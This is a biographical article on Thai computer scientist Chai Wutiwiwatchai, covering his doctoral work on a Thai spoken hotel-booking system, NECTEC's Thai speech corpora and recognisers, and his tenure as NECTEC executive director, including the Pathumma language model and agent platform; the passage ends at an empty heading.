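# Chai Wutiwiwatchai: from Thai speech research to directing NECTEC

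## Education and doctoral research on understanding spoken Thai

Chai Wutiwiwatchai (ชัย วุฒิวิวัฒน์ชัย) is a Thai computer scientist who specialised in speech and language technology and worked on the basic tools of Thai speech processing. He later became executive director of the National Electronics and Computer Technology Center (NECTEC), Thailand's state research centre for electronics and computing. Following Thai usage, he is called by his given name, Chai, though his papers carry his surname, Wutiwiwatchai. The journalist Boonruang, in *Promoting digital from the bottom up*, described him as the first NECTEC director to be promoted directly from head of a research unit rather than from deputy director. An OECD profile from 2022 or later also credits him with a part in Thailand's national AI strategy.

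NECTEC is part of the National Science and Technology Development Agency (NSTDA). It began on 16 September 1986 as a project under the Ministry of Science, Technology and Energy, and became a national centre in 1991, when a new law set up NSTDA. It does research in electronics and computing, supports such research elsewhere, and brings researchers together with industry. According to its *About us* page, NSTDA is an autonomous government agency attached to the ministry for higher education and science, whose minister chairs its governing board. Its duties include research, engineering design, technology transfer and the training of scientists. NECTEC is one of its four national research centres, according to *National Science and Technology*, a page from the office of Thailand's Eastern Economic Corridor.

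### Degrees and the move to Japan

According to a biography from the journal publisher MECS Press, Chai received a B.Eng. in electrical engineering with first-class honours from Thammasat University in 1994, an M.Eng. in the same field from Chulalongkorn University in 1998, and a Ph.D. in computer science from the Tokyo Institute of Technology in 2004. The master's date is uncertain, because the author note in *The Development of a Thai Spoken Dialogue System*, his 2006 summary of his doctoral work, gives it as 1997.

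He also dated his research at NECTEC from 1997, before his doctorate. In 2001 he won a Japanese government scholarship to study in the laboratory of Sadaoki Furui, a speech researcher at the Tokyo Institute of Technology. It is unclear from either biography whether he stayed on NECTEC's staff while in Japan. The papers he wrote there list only the university's address, but the author note presents his time at NECTEC as continuous. Neither biography gives the title of his thesis or explicitly names his supervisor, though Furui ran the laboratory and co-wrote the main papers.

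Wutiwiwatchai was already working on Thai speech when he left. He had co-written a survey of Thai speech recognition in 1998, and in 2000 he and three other NECTEC researchers, including Sornlertlamvanich and Potipiti, published *The State of the Art in Thai Language Processing*, a short review of the whole field.

### Speech technology and the Thai language

Speech recognition turns recorded speech into text, and speech synthesis turns text into spoken audio. Spoken language understanding extracts what the speaker wants, and the details they have given, from the recognised words. An automatic booking service that works by voice needs all three, plus a dialogue manager to select each reply.

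Thai complicates each of these steps. Written Thai has no spaces between words and no mark for the end of a sentence. Sornlertlamvanich and colleagues illustrated the problem with the English string "GODISNOWHERE", which a reader can split into "God is now here" or "God is nowhere". Speech recognisers of that period relied on a table of how likely each word was to follow the ones before it, and building that table required deciding where each word began and ended. Jongtaveesataporn, Thienlikit and colleagues, including Chai and Furui, were still working on this step in their 2007 paper *Towards Better Language Modeling for Thai LVCSR*. Word segmentation also matters for speech synthesis. *Thai Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, by Chai, Hansakunbuntheung and colleagues, reported that Thai researchers had put much of their effort into analysing the text before converting it to sound.

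Thai is also a tonal language, so changing a syllable's pitch can produce a different word. Wutiwiwatchai and Supnithi pointed out in *Recent Advance of Speech and Language Processing Technologies in Thailand* that Thai has five tones but only four written tone marks. The letters are generally a weak guide to pronunciation.

Thai has few grammatical clues for a program to use. It has no articles, verb conjugations or noun declensions, and speakers often leave the tense to context. Word order matters inside a phrase, but Wutiwiwatchai, following an earlier Thai grammar, observed that phrases can come in almost any order and that one often interrupts another. Parsers that rely on fixed sentence patterns therefore handle Thai poorly.

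Data was also scarce. In 2000 the only Thai text corpus open to researchers was ORCHID, nine megabytes of text with a part-of-speech tag on each word. Most work on speech recognition dealt with isolated words, because recognising continuous speech requires a large collection of transcribed recordings. Kasuriya, Jitsuhiro and Kikui had no Thai speech database for their 2002 study, *Thai Speech Recognition by Acoustic Models Mapped from Japanese*. They started with models of Japanese sounds, matched them to Thai sounds using the International Phonetic Alphabet, and adjusted them with the little Thai speech they had.

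### A hotel booking system in three versions

The doctoral research centred on the Thai Interactive Hotel Reservation Agent, or TIRA. A customer pressed a button and talked. The program showed the number of guests and the dates on a small screen, and replied in text and in a synthetic voice from NECTEC. Customers could answer the program's questions or break in with their own at any point, which researchers call mixed initiative. Wutiwiwatchai and Furui (2004) claimed in *Belief-based nonlinear rescoring in Thai speech understanding* that TIRA was the first spoken dialogue system in Thai, and Chai repeated the claim in 2006.

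The first version used mostly handwritten rules, and its weakest part was the understanding component. In the first trial with users, the rules had no category for what 14.9% of utterances expressed. Writing more rules required linguists and tended to introduce contradictions, so the two researchers turned to a model that could learn from examples.

They had no examples to learn from, so they set up a web page that imitated a booking conversation. Thai speakers typed their replies as they would say them. In November and December 2002, the page collected 6,083 usable sentences from 150 people. The old rule-based program first labelled the sentences roughly, and one staff member without linguistic training then corrected the labels at about two hundred sentences an hour.

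The trained model works in three stages. *Hybrid Statistical and Structural Semantic Modeling for Thai Multi-Stage Spoken Language Understanding*, a 2004 workshop paper by Wutiwiwatchai and Furui, illustrates them with a request printed in English, "two nights from the sixth of July".

The first stage extracts concepts, small units of meaning such as the booking date, the number of nights or the number of people. Each of the 75 concepts has its own weighted finite-state transducer, a network of states joined by arrows that accepts a string of words if some path through the network matches it. Arrows for words that belong to the concept have a weight of −1 and those for filler words have a weight of 0, so the path with the lowest total covers the longest run of relevant words. For the sample request, the date transducer accepts "from the sixth of July" and tags "sixth" as the check-in day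 and "July" as the check-in month. The transducer for length of stay accepts "two nights" and tags "two".

The program then identifies the speaker's goal. It writes the result of the first stage as a list of 75 zeros and ones, here with a one for the date and a one for the number of nights. A neural network with 100 hidden units maps this list onto one of 42 goals, in this case giving the details the hotel needs for a booking. The network receives only the presence or absence of concepts, not the words themselves. It can output only one goal per utterance, but this limit mattered little because just 1.1% of the utterances in their largest corpus had more than one.

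In the last stage, simple rules fill in the values by copying the tagged words into a fixed template with a year, month and day for both check-in and check-out. "Sixth" and "July" become 04-07-06. The rules supply the year, 2004, which the speaker didn't mention. The check-out date stays blank because the speaker gave a length of stay but no departure date.

This design suits a language with loose word order because the words that form a concept need not be adjacent. In "there is a pool, right?", the words "there is" and "right" together form the concept of asking whether the hotel provides something, and "right" also belongs to a second concept, the yes-or-no question. The design also saved labour because annotators had to mark only the relevant words.

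### Rules against statistics

Wutiwiwatchai and Furui first tested an early form of the model in 2003. In this version, the network used numerical scores for each concept. *Combination of Finite State Automata and Neural Network for Spoken Language Understanding* compared it with the handwritten rules on 403 utterances from the trial of the first TIRA. The recogniser had a word error rate of 30.3% on this speech. From its output, the rules found the right goal for 54.2% of the utterances and the neural network for 70.0%. With exact transcripts, the figures rose to 60.6% and 82.6%.

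Much of that gain may have come from better coverage, since the share of utterances outside the system's categories fell from 14.9% to 0.5% between the two versions. The researchers also tried two other classifiers on the recognised speech. Support vector machines, a standard method of the time, reached 59.3%, and a simpler probabilistic method reached 65.3%. But the support vector machines scored only 63.2% on their own training sentences, so they may have been a poor fit for the set-up, and the comparison is weak evidence about the method in general.

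The 2004 paper took up a different contest, inside the first stage. The transducers formed a grammar. Although the program derived it from training sentences, it behaved as a set of rules does: it accepted the word patterns in those sentences and rejected everything else, so a single misrecognised word could spoil a match. The statistical alternative was a bigram tagger, which gives every word a label and picks the sequence of labels *L* with the highest joint probability with the words *W*:

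P(W, L) ≈ ∏ P(wₜ, lₜ | wₜ₋₁, lₜ₋₁)

Each word and its label depend only on the word and label just before. The tagger therefore always produces an answer, even for a garbled sentence, but it uses very little context. "July" may be the month of check-in or check-out, and the word that shows which may be several words away.

The hybrid, which they named the logical n-gram model, runs the tagger first and keeps its 80 best label sequences. The grammar then adds a bonus to the score of each sequence for every word that fits a valid pattern:

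Score = Σ (log P(wₜ, lₜ | wₜ₋₁, lₜ₋₁) + λₜ)

Here λₜ equals a constant λ for a word that fits and 0 otherwise. If λ is zero, the grammar only removes sequences that don't match its patterns. The researchers set λ to 1.0 after tests on separate data showed that rewarding longer valid patterns helped. If the grammar rejects all 80 sequences, the system uses the tagger's first choice.

For this experiment they trained the models on 5,869 typed sentences, tuned them on 500 spoken utterances and tested them on another 601. The recogniser got 79.0% of the words in the test set right. The scores, in per cent, were:

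| Measure | Grammar, recognised speech | Tagger, recognised speech | Hybrid, recognised speech | Grammar, exact transcript | Hybrid, exact transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts (F-measure) | 76.5 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 78.9 | 91.4 |
| Goals correct | 71.4 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 81.2 | 83.5 |
| Values correct | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.2 | 75.7 | 76.8 |

The F-measure combines the share of detected concepts that are correct with the share of true concepts that the program detects. The tagger was much better than the grammar at finding concepts, mainly because the grammar accepted many that were not there, but much worse at filling in values, where the distant context word matters. The hybrid takes its concepts and goals from the tagger, so its scores for those are the same, and it uses the grammar only for values. Its lead over the grammar alone on values is slight, at 2.1 points, or about nine of the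 439 values, and Wutiwiwatchai and Furui reported no test of statistical significance. The stronger argument for the hybrid is that it did well on all three measures. It was also faster than the grammar alone, which needs 75 transducer operations for every utterance. The hybrid needs one for the tagger and one for each concept found, or three for the sample request.

Using the recogniser's 50 best guesses instead of only its top one raised the accuracy of values by a further 3.9% in relative terms, which closed about a quarter of the gap between recognised speech and exact transcripts.

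The third version of TIRA also used the state of the conversation, such as the program's last question, to re-rank the likely goals. It gave each interpretation a confidence score so that it could reject doubtful ones, an idea from Wutiwiwatchai and Furui (2003), *Confidence scoring for ANN-based spoken language understanding*. Wutiwiwatchai reported 15.6% correct rejections and 5.4% false ones. Rejection lowered goal accuracy from 83.3% to 78.8%, but he judged it worthwhile because it kept harmful errors out of the dialogue. More conversations succeeded with each version, though newcomers did much worse than people who knew the system. He concluded that hotel booking still needed extensive work before it could be practical.

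These results date from the early 2000s and cover a single task with a vocabulary of about 850 words. Language models have since changed the method by providing a general representation of text, which researchers once had to build concept by concept. In *Intent Mining of Thai Phone Call Text Using a Stacking Ensemble Classifier*, for example, Sanchan identified callers' intentions from numerical representations of Thai text produced with GPT-3.

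## Speech and language research units led at NECTEC

After his doctorate in 2004, Chai worked at NECTEC on large collections of recorded speech, a recogniser for continuous Thai and a natural synthetic voice, all of which Thai speech research had lacked when he left for Japan. He headed a laboratory and later directed a research unit of several laboratories. He had written his main doctoral papers with Furui alone, but some of the NECTEC papers have nine or more authors, so it is harder to tell what he did himself.

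### From laboratory head to unit director

Chai did his early work at NECTEC in its Software and Language Engineering Laboratory. *Thai Text-Dependent Speaker Identification by ANN with Two Different Time Normalization Techniques*, which he wrote there with Sae-tang and Tanprasert, used a neural network to identify people by how they said Thai digits. By 2008 he was in the Human Language Technology Laboratory. A MECS Press biography published with a March 2012 paper lists him as head of that laboratory.

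By 2016 he was directing the Intelligent Informatics Research Unit, according to his author note in a paper from that year. NECTEC's website lists five laboratories in the unit, covering human language technology, image technology, biomedical signal processing, digital media informatics, and knowledge elicitation and archiving, so his responsibilities extended well beyond speech. No other NECTEC research unit had as many of the fifteen laboratories. NECTEC as a whole had 663 staff in the 2015 fiscal year, 421 of them in research and development, according to its *Annual Report 2015* (2016).

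The start dates of both posts are uncertain, but he had left the second by 26 January 2019, when The Nation's *Building ecosystem for innovation* described him as NECTEC's director. By June 2022, NECTEC's Artificial Intelligence Research Group included a Speech and Text Understanding team for Thai speech and language.

### Recording Thai speech

A speech corpus is a collection of transcribed recordings used to train and test speech systems. NECTEC's largest in the mid-2000s was LOTUS, which it designed for dictation software with a 5,000-word vocabulary. In *Thai Speech Processing Activities at NECTEC*, Wutiwiwatchai (2006) reported that the corpus contained 70 hours of read speech from 48 speakers and dated it to 2005. Two Thai universities collaborated on LOTUS.

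The speakers read two sets of sentences in quiet rooms and offices. One set was phonetically balanced, meaning that it covered the sounds of Thai, and the other came from newspapers and covered the 5,000 words. *Phonetically Distributed Continuous Speech Corpus for Thai Language* (2002) describes a way to choose the phonetically balanced sentences. A program converts candidate sentences into phonetic symbols, and people correct its mistakes. Correcting every candidate by hand would take too long, so the selection runs in repeated rounds.

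Kasuriya and four colleagues introduced LOTUS in a 2003 paper. Chai was still in Tokyo at the time and was not a co-author. His documented involvement came later, when he used LOTUS in his own research and helped build the corpora that followed it.

Outside researchers have had limited access to this material. According to *PyThaiNLP* (2023), a paper on an open-source toolkit for Thai text, the licences of the LOTUS corpora are not fully open. The *Lotus Corpus v1.0* page of the Montreal Forced Aligner, a project that matches recordings to their transcripts, describes a version with a non-commercial licence. This version has only 5.92 hours of speech but 96 speakers, half of them women. That is twice as many speakers as in the corpus Chai described in 2006, so this version can't simply be an extract from it.

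People talk differently from how they read aloud, and the later corpora moved closer to everyday speech. Chai co-wrote a 2007 paper on a corpus made with a Thai telephone company, containing ten hours of speech from telephone conversations. He also worked with Furui's group on broadcast news corpora that included about 17 hours of speech. Jongtaveesataporn, Wutiwiwatchai and colleagues called them the first in Thai in *Thai Broadcast News Corpus Construction and Evaluation*. NECTEC then began a larger news collection, LOTUS-BN, with a target of 100 hours. In the first 60 hours, Chotimongkol, Saykhum and colleagues, including Chai, counted about 26,000 different words, a third of them names and similar expressions. Names are difficult for any recogniser with a fixed word list because new ones constantly appear in the news.

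The next corpus, LOTUS-SOC, covered both noise and informal language. Nearly 200 people read aloud Twitter messages that the researchers had selected to resemble speech. A smartphone application recorded them in quiet rooms and in six noisy settings: cafeterias, busy streets, cars or buses, trains, shopping malls and fast-food restaurants. The speech was on average about 8 decibels louder than the background. Although the messages were read aloud rather than spoken spontaneously, they gave the recogniser informal wording that newspapers lacked.

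### A recogniser without a fixed vocabulary

*Toward benchmarking a general-domain Thai LVCSR System* (Chotimongkol, Saykhum and colleagues, 2010), which Chai co-authored, reported the first benchmark on LOTUS. The word error rate was 24.4% on speech read aloud in a quiet place. This rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken.

In 2012 NECTEC turned to open-vocabulary speech recognition, which means accepting any word in any setting. *Recent Advance of Thai Open-Vocabulary Automatic Speech Recognition*, by Wutiwiwatchai, Chunwijitra and colleagues, described the result in 2016. The work started from a 2012–2013 system with three main parts. An acoustic model estimated which speech sounds the audio contained, a dictionary linked sounds to words, and a language model estimated which words were likely to follow one another. The free toolkit Kaldi merged these into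 one large weighted finite-state transducer, the kind of network Chai had used to find concepts in hotel bookings. The recogniser then searched this network for the most probable sentence.

The researchers trained the acoustic model on 224 hours of speech: 55 from LOTUS, 147 from LOTUS-BN and 22 from users of a speech-translation application. They trained the language model on 66.7 million words, mostly from web forums. Both datasets were small by international standards. The researchers compared them with Google's English voice search, which was trained on more than 5,000 hours of speech and 230 billion words and had an error rate below 20%.

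They first changed the dictionary. The original system listed more than 140,000 words and still missed new ones, and a longer list would have made similar words easier to confuse. They kept common words whole and split rarer ones into pseudo-morphemes, pieces of writing that usually correspond to one syllable. A piece covers more than one syllable where Thai spelling does not let them be separated cleanly. For example, วัฒนธรรม ("culture") is split into วัฒน, which has three syllables, and ธรรม. Chai had already worked on such units with Furui's group, in the 2007 paper by Jongtaveesataporn and colleagues. The final dictionary had 59,835 entries, including 11,035 pseudo-morphemes, which the recogniser could combine into words that were not in its training data.

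The second change was to train on noisy speech from LOTUS-SOC as well as clean speech. The researchers also tried a newer way of representing the audio, together with two training methods that teach a model to separate easily confused sounds. These were maximum phone error (MPE) and maximum mutual information (MMI). The word error rates, in per cent, were:

| Acoustic model | Original training speech | Clean and noisy training speech |
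|---|---|---|
| Original method | 50.4 | 34.9 |
| New features with MPE | 63.8 | 43.3 |
| New features with MMI | 49.1 | 32.4 |

Most of the improvement came from adding recordings of noisy speech, which reduced error by 15.5 points with the original method. The best of the new methods reduced it by only another 2.5. However, 5,586 of the 10,642 test utterances also came from LOTUS-SOC, so the test favoured a system trained on that corpus, and the gain on other noisy speech may have been smaller.

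The third change was to the language model, which had learned mainly from written text. The researchers built a second model from the Twitter messages, which contained 3.2 million words, and combined the two:

log P(W) = λ log P_baseline(W) + (1 − λ) log P_SOC(W)

Here P(W) is the probability of a word sequence *W*, and λ is the original model's weight, which they tuned to 0.68. This lowered the error rate to 29.0%, a relative reduction of 42.5% from the original 50.4%. The paper does not state whether the messages read by the test speakers were left out of the second model. If they were included, the last part of the gain is overstated.

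A public service also had to be quick. The old system processed speech only after receiving the whole recording, so the new one cut speech into short pieces on the user's device, compressed them and sent them to the server while the person was still talking. On a slow mobile connection, the time from the start of speech to the finished text fell from about 3 times the length of the recording to about 1.2 times. A ten-second sentence therefore appeared about two seconds after the speaker stopped. To reach this speed, the researchers dropped a second pass with a more detailed language model, even though it made the text more accurate.

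The 2016 paper named deep neural networks as the next step. In slides from about the same time, Wutiwiwatchai and Supnithi reported a system trained on 773 hours of speech. In real noise, its error rate was 35% with the older statistical acoustic model and 18% with a neural network, a reduction of nearly half. The 35% figure is higher than the earlier 29.0%, so the tests were probably different.

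### The Vaja voice and two reviews

NECTEC's speech synthesis program, Vaja, predates Chai's leadership. *30 Years of NECTEC*, the centre's anniversary book (คัมภีรานนท์ and เนื้อทอง, 2016), dates the research to 1997 and connects it with earlier work on machine translation and text search. Early versions joined short fragments of recorded speech. From 2003, Vaja selected its fragments from a 13-hour corpus of one woman's speech, which improved the sound but took up a lot of storage.

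Chai was the lead author of a 2007 method for shrinking that corpus. The original design included every pair of neighbouring sounds in Thai, with every tone. He and his colleagues dropped pairs in which one sound hardly affects the other. They also stopped recording separate tones for unvoiced sounds, which have no pitch of their own. Wutiwiwatchai, Supnithi and Kosawat reported in *Speech-to-Speech Translation Activities in Thailand* that this removed about 30% of the corpus without making the voice worse.

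Pronunciation was the other main problem. In 2006 Chai and three colleagues published a method for converting Thai spelling into sounds. In 2016 he and another group published one that reduced the share of words with an error from 24.8% to 13.7%, according to a review of Thai speech synthesis by Chai and colleagues. The newer method handled most of the syllables that are spoken but not written in loanwords from Pali and Sanskrit. It did not solve the problem of words whose tone differs from the one their spelling indicates.

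English words in Thai text needed separate treatment. Chai co-wrote a 2007 method that gave the right Thai pronunciation for 53.3% of syllables and a 2013 method that reached 76%. There was no agreed standard for how Thai speakers should pronounce such words, so some of the remaining errors depended on which pronunciation was counted as correct. In 2011 he led work on a voice that blended a Thai and an English acoustic model and let users choose how strong the Thai accent should be in English words.

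That synthesis review covers 2007 to 2016 and continues an earlier one, *Thai speech processing technology: A review*, which Chai and Furui published in *Speech Communication* in 2007. The earlier review described the usual structure of a Thai speech synthesiser and summarised research on dividing Thai text into words up to about 2005. Wutiwiwatchai and Furui (2009) is a one-page corrigendum to the 2007 review. The review remained a standard reference for some time, and *PyThaiNLP* still pointed readers to it in 2023.

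Chai also co-wrote the paper on BEST 2009, a NECTEC contest for programs that divide Thai text into words. The series ran until 2012, and competitors trained their programs on the same five-million-word corpus. The best result was above 97% accuracy. *PyThaiNLP* credits the contest with the release of more open-source programs for the task.

### Speech translation with Asian partners

At the end of 2006, NECTEC began a three-year project to translate speech between English and Thai for foreign travellers. The first prototype translated only from English to Thai and used mostly existing parts. A recogniser from Carnegie Mellon University turned the traveller's English into text. NECTEC's Parsit, a translation program with more than 900 handwritten rules, translated the text into Thai, and Vaja converted the Thai text to speech.

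Each part passed only its single best answer to the next, so the translator could not recover from a misheard word. The English language model was also very small. The researchers had written its training text by hand, using 210 sentence patterns and 480 words. Users had to press a button before speaking, which reduced recognition errors.

Translation in the other direction required Thai recognition and a large set of matching sentences. To get the sentences, NECTEC joined A-STAR, an Asian research consortium started by the Japanese institute ATR. ATR supplied a collection of travel phrases, and the Thai version had 20,000 sentences. A-STAR later grew into U-STAR, whose members linked their systems over the internet so that a phone application could translate among many languages. The 22 hours of application recordings used in NECTEC's later recogniser came from this work. Chai's ACL Anthology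 page, *Chai Wutiwiwatchai*, lists his keynote on the approach, "Toward universal network-based speech translation", at a 2012 international workshop.

NECTEC itself hosted a related project, ASEAN-MT, from 2012 to 2015. It built a public service for translating text among nine Southeast Asian languages and English, with 200,000 parallel texts. Wutiwiwatchai and Supnithi presented the results, though Wutiwiwatchai's own part in the project is unclear. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. English to Vietnamese scored 57.3 but Burmese to Lao only 5.3, so the service was of little use for some of the language pairs that other translation systems were least likely to cover. Users rated the service 3.5 out of 5 on average.

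### ThaiMOOC and two recognitions

Chai also worked on online education in these years. ThaiMOOC is the system through which Thai Cyber University offers massive open online courses. The OECD profile *Chai Wutiwiwatchai* and an English biography from the Thai-Nichi Institute of Technology both say he led its development. A Thai biography from the same institute (2023) says only that he took part. The three texts are otherwise nearly the same, so the two English ones are not independent evidence that he led the work. His author note in the 2016 recognition paper lists "nation-wide e-Learning" among his collaborative projects, which suggests that he was involved by then.

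According to the same profiles, the *Bangkok Post* included him among 66 young leaders shaping Thailand's future in 2014. In 2015 he was runner-up for the Outstanding Technologist award, given by a Thai foundation that promotes science and technology under the king's patronage. None of the profiles gives the reason for the award, which may have been his speech research, ThaiMOOC or something else.

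## Executive director of NECTEC

Chai probably became executive director in October 2018. The date is an inference from NSTDA's recruitment notices, which do not name the sitting director. NSTDA stated in its call for applicants, *การรับสมัครบุคคลเพื่อคัดเลือกเป็นผู้อำนวยการศูนย์เทคโนโลยีอิเล็กทรอนิกส์และคอมพิวเตอร์แห่งชาติ* (2021), that the director's term would end on 1 October 2022. Directors serve four-year terms, so this one should have begun around October 2018.

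Sarun Sumriddetchkajorn was probably Chai's immediate predecessor. According to NECTEC, he was executive director in May 2018, when he chaired a meeting of a Southeast Asian committee on microelectronics and information technology. The Nation described Chai as director in January 2019, and a university notice, KPRU's *กิจกรรม Executive Talk the Series By TSP EP.2*, gave him the same title for a talk on 10 July 2020.

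### Two terms and an unclear succession

A director may serve two consecutive terms. Chai's second term probably began in October 2022, since he still held the post in 2023 and 2026. NSTDA advertised the job again in November 2025. *การรับสมัครบุคคลเพื่อคัดเลือกเป็นผู้อำนวยการศูนย์เทคโนโลยีอิเล็กทรอนิกส์และคอมพิวเตอร์แห่งชาติ* (2025) gave 1 October 2026 as the end of the current term. If Chai served both terms in full, the rules barred him from a third consecutive term.

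The last dated source confirming Chai as director is a press release of 4 September 2026 about NECTEC's fortieth anniversary. It is unclear who has led the centre since 1 October. On 22 November, Post Today's *เนคเทคชู 3 ยุทธศาสตร์ AI ภาครัฐไทย ดันสู่การสร้างคุณค่าจริง* (2026) described Marut Buranarach as acting deputy director, but NECTEC has several deputies, so his title does not show who was director. NECTEC's *About* web page lists Chai as executive director with four deputies, none of them Marut, which suggests that the deputies changed at some point. An undated NSTDA leadership page also names Chai as NECTEC's director, but it may predate the end of his term.

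### From a research unit to the top post

Chai became director straight from heading a research unit, without first serving as deputy director. Boonruang described this as a first for NECTEC, but it may not have required an exception to the rules. In 2021 and 2025, NSTDA accepted applicants from research institutes who had led a research unit or held a higher post, though the rules for the 2018 selection may have differed. Running NECTEC's largest research unit had already given Chai experience of managing work outside speech.

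The 2021 notice gives a detailed account of how NSTDA chose a director. A subcommittee first scored written applications, and candidates needed at least 75% to continue. Those who passed submitted two short papers, one assessing NECTEC's previous four years and the other setting out a vision for the next four. They then discussed their ideas with the subcommittee, which gave equal weight to five criteria:

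- leadership and management
- strategic thinking
- the ability to find resources, together with a research record
- communication and cooperation
- professional and moral standing

NSTDA invited applications in 2021 even though the sitting director could serve again, so reappointment was not automatic. It is unclear whether anyone competed with Chai for the second term.

By 2025, when NSTDA was seeking Chai's successor, it had made its first-round criteria more explicitly commercial. Its notice four years earlier gave journal articles, conference papers and books as examples of research experience, and also counted keynote invitations, awards and patents. In the later notice, NSTDA asked for both research experience and success in bringing results to market. It also set a pass mark of 85% for the final round.

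The director runs the centre and supervises its staff, but has limited independence. New appointments are proposed to the head of NSTDA, who, together with NECTEC's executive board and NSTDA's governing board, oversees the director's work. Chai also sat on NECTEC's board as its secretary, and one of his deputies, Sawit Kasuriya, lead author of the 2003 paper on the LOTUS speech corpus, was assistant secretary. Because NECTEC is a large organisation supervised at several levels, few of its results during these years can be credited to Chai alone.

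### The first-term programme

In January 2022, during Chai's first term, NECTEC posted a profile that listed eight target outputs: sensors, AI services, big data, precision farming, smart factories, smart cities, science education and digital wellness. The centre also planned to keep funding for frontier technology and to put more of its research into practical use.

Chai gave examples of such use at NECTEC's fortieth anniversary in 2026. The clearest big data example is TPMAP, which helps the government identify where to act against inequality. KidBright teaches young people to code, which fits the science education target. In health, Thai School Lunch helps schools plan nutritious meals, and DentiiScan, a Thai-made machine, takes three-dimensional dental X-rays.

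These examples are weak evidence about the first-term programme, because Chai presented them as achievements from the centre's forty years and did not say when each began. None is a product aimed mainly at sensors or smart cities, though he gave only a selection. The evidence is stronger for AI services, because NECTEC released a language model in 2024, during Chai's second term, and built several government services on it.

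### Tools for Thai AI developers

In April 2023, Chai told The Nation that he wanted NECTEC to give Thai engineers and start-ups affordable tools and a place to develop their own AI. He also wanted it to introduce small start-ups to large companies and help government agencies adopt AI. The interview, *Nectec gears up to facilitate AI development in Thailand* (2023), spells his surname "Wutitiwatchai".

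Chai said that AI Thailand, a national programme, would provide three kinds of infrastructure: a government data centre and cloud service, a supercomputer, and a platform on which developers could expand their systems. He expected government demand to create business for private companies, which would supply digital services to the public. He said Thailand would have an effective system for developing and applying AI by 2027.

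He thought the country already had adequate electricity, internet access, 5G, cloud services and data centres, but lacked skilled AI engineers, shared data and technology of its own. He considered its dependence on foreign technology a danger.

Some of the infrastructure followed, including LANTA, a supercomputer that Post Today lists among the foundations that the first phase of the national AI plan laid between 2022 and 2024. But in its November 2026 account of a talk by Marut, Post Today also reported that Thailand still had to close gaps in computing power and security. Chai's 2023 assessment of the country's readiness was therefore too optimistic about computing, or at least did not account for how much more of it AI would need. Evidence on start-ups is harder to find, and the programme is hard to assess because the interview gives no target for how many NECTEC would support.

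### The Sustainable Manufacturing Center

The Sustainable Manufacturing Center is in Thailand's Eastern Economic Corridor of Innovation (EECi) and corresponds to the smart factory target in NECTEC's programme. The Thai biography from the Thai-Nichi Institute of Technology credits Chai with helping to establish it in 2019 as part of the zone's development plan. According to the OECD profile, *Chai Wutiwiwatchai*, he has played a "vital part" in driving the centre since that year.

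The Thai wording covers the founding, while the English wording suggests continuing involvement, but both describe a shared effort. NSTDA also has its own executive vice president for EECi, so responsibility for the zone extends beyond NECTEC. Neither biography describes the centre's services or how many factories have used them, and his part in setting up the centre isn't evidence of its effect on manufacturing.

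### Pathumma LLM

NECTEC released Pathumma LLM in 2024. It is a large language model, an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. According to NSTDA's press release *เนคเทค สวทช. เปิดเส้นทาง “ปทุมมา”* (15 September 2026), the model draws on more than twenty years of NECTEC research into Thai text and speech. Chai led part of that research, but the release presents the model as the responsibility of Vataya Chunwijitra, who directs the AI research group, and Sarawoot Kongyoung, who heads the Pathumma project.

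The model has modes for text, images and audio. Anyone can download it for free from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and run it on their own computers. An agency can therefore use it without sending confidential documents to an outside company.

Post Today reports that NECTEC developed Thai language models such as ThaiLLM before extending the work to Pathumma. Neither this article nor the press release gives Pathumma's size, its training data or the exact version of any model it started from, so it is unclear how much of Pathumma NECTEC trained from scratch and how much it adapted.

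Vataya said that foreign models still handled Thai language, context and culture less well than models made specifically for Thai. The NSTDA release gives no test scores and does not name the foreign models, so the statement is a developer's opinion of its own product. A useful test would compare Pathumma with current foreign models on the same unseen Thai tasks and report text, images and audio separately, since a model may do well in one and poorly in another. The test would also need repeating, because a result from 2024 is weak evidence about the foreign models available in late 2026.

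Privacy is a reason to use Pathumma whether or not it is better at Thai. The same reason applies to openly downloadable foreign models, which an agency can also install.

During 2025 NECTEC turned the model into services for office work:

| Service | Purpose |
|---|---|
| DocChat | Answers questions from documents |
| DocGen | Drafts official documents, such as terms of reference and project proposals |
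| DocTOR | Checks documents |
| PartiiNote | Transcribes and summarises meetings |
| LangMind | Lets agencies build chatbots from their own documents |

PartiiNote is the closest of these to Chai's earlier research, since it must first turn Thai speech into text. LangMind, like his hotel booking system, has a way of handling doubtful cases. In those cases, it refers the user to a member of staff. It also cites the agency's documents in each answer so that people can check them.

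The Revenue Department uses an assistant based on these services for internal work, and universities use an AI tutor. Other applications cover tax, government purchasing, farming and water resources. The NSTDA release is good evidence that agencies have adopted the services, but not that they work well, because it gives no figures for the number of users, the accuracy of the answers or the time saved.

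### From answering questions to completing tasks

In September 2026 NECTEC announced Pathumma Connect, a platform for AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of actions for a user. With Pathumma Connect, an assistant is meant to check whether a person qualifies for a benefit, prepare the documents, fill in the form and follow the application's progress in one conversation, where an ordinary chatbot might only explain how to apply.

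It does this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI models to other software. An agency's system offers functions, such as looking up a record or submitting a form, and describes the information each one needs. The model chooses a function, supplies that information, and uses the result to decide on the next step. With a common format, developers do not have to design a new kind of connection for every combination of model and government database.

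This also makes mistakes more serious, because an agent that misreads a request could submit the wrong form, where a chatbot might just give a misleading answer. NECTEC mentions secure access rights for the part of the platform that holds an organisation's internal knowledge, but its announcement does not cover when a person must approve an action or how an agency can reverse one.

NECTEC planned the platform for seven areas: agriculture, government, water, travel, culture, education and organisations' internal knowledge. In its release, NSTDA first describes all seven as covered but later lists extending the platform to all seven as a next step, so some were probably unfinished in September.

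The government part was still a prototype, which NECTEC was building with the Office of the Public Sector Development Commission, the body responsible for reforming the Thai civil service. It would let people ask about several agencies' services in one place and get answers with sources. The pilot involved five agencies, responsible for local administration, land, food and medicines, tax, and the protection of rights and liberties.

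Sarawoot wanted every government agency to have an AI assistant without having to build one from scratch. Agencies that lacked a chatbot could make one with LangMind, and the rest could connect theirs through a shared programming interface. NECTEC and its partners planned to develop this into a central AI platform for government, which would reduce duplicate spending. By November, according to Post Today, the centre was also working with the Digital Government Development Agency to link government chatbots on education, agriculture and water management.

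### Plans at the fortieth anniversary

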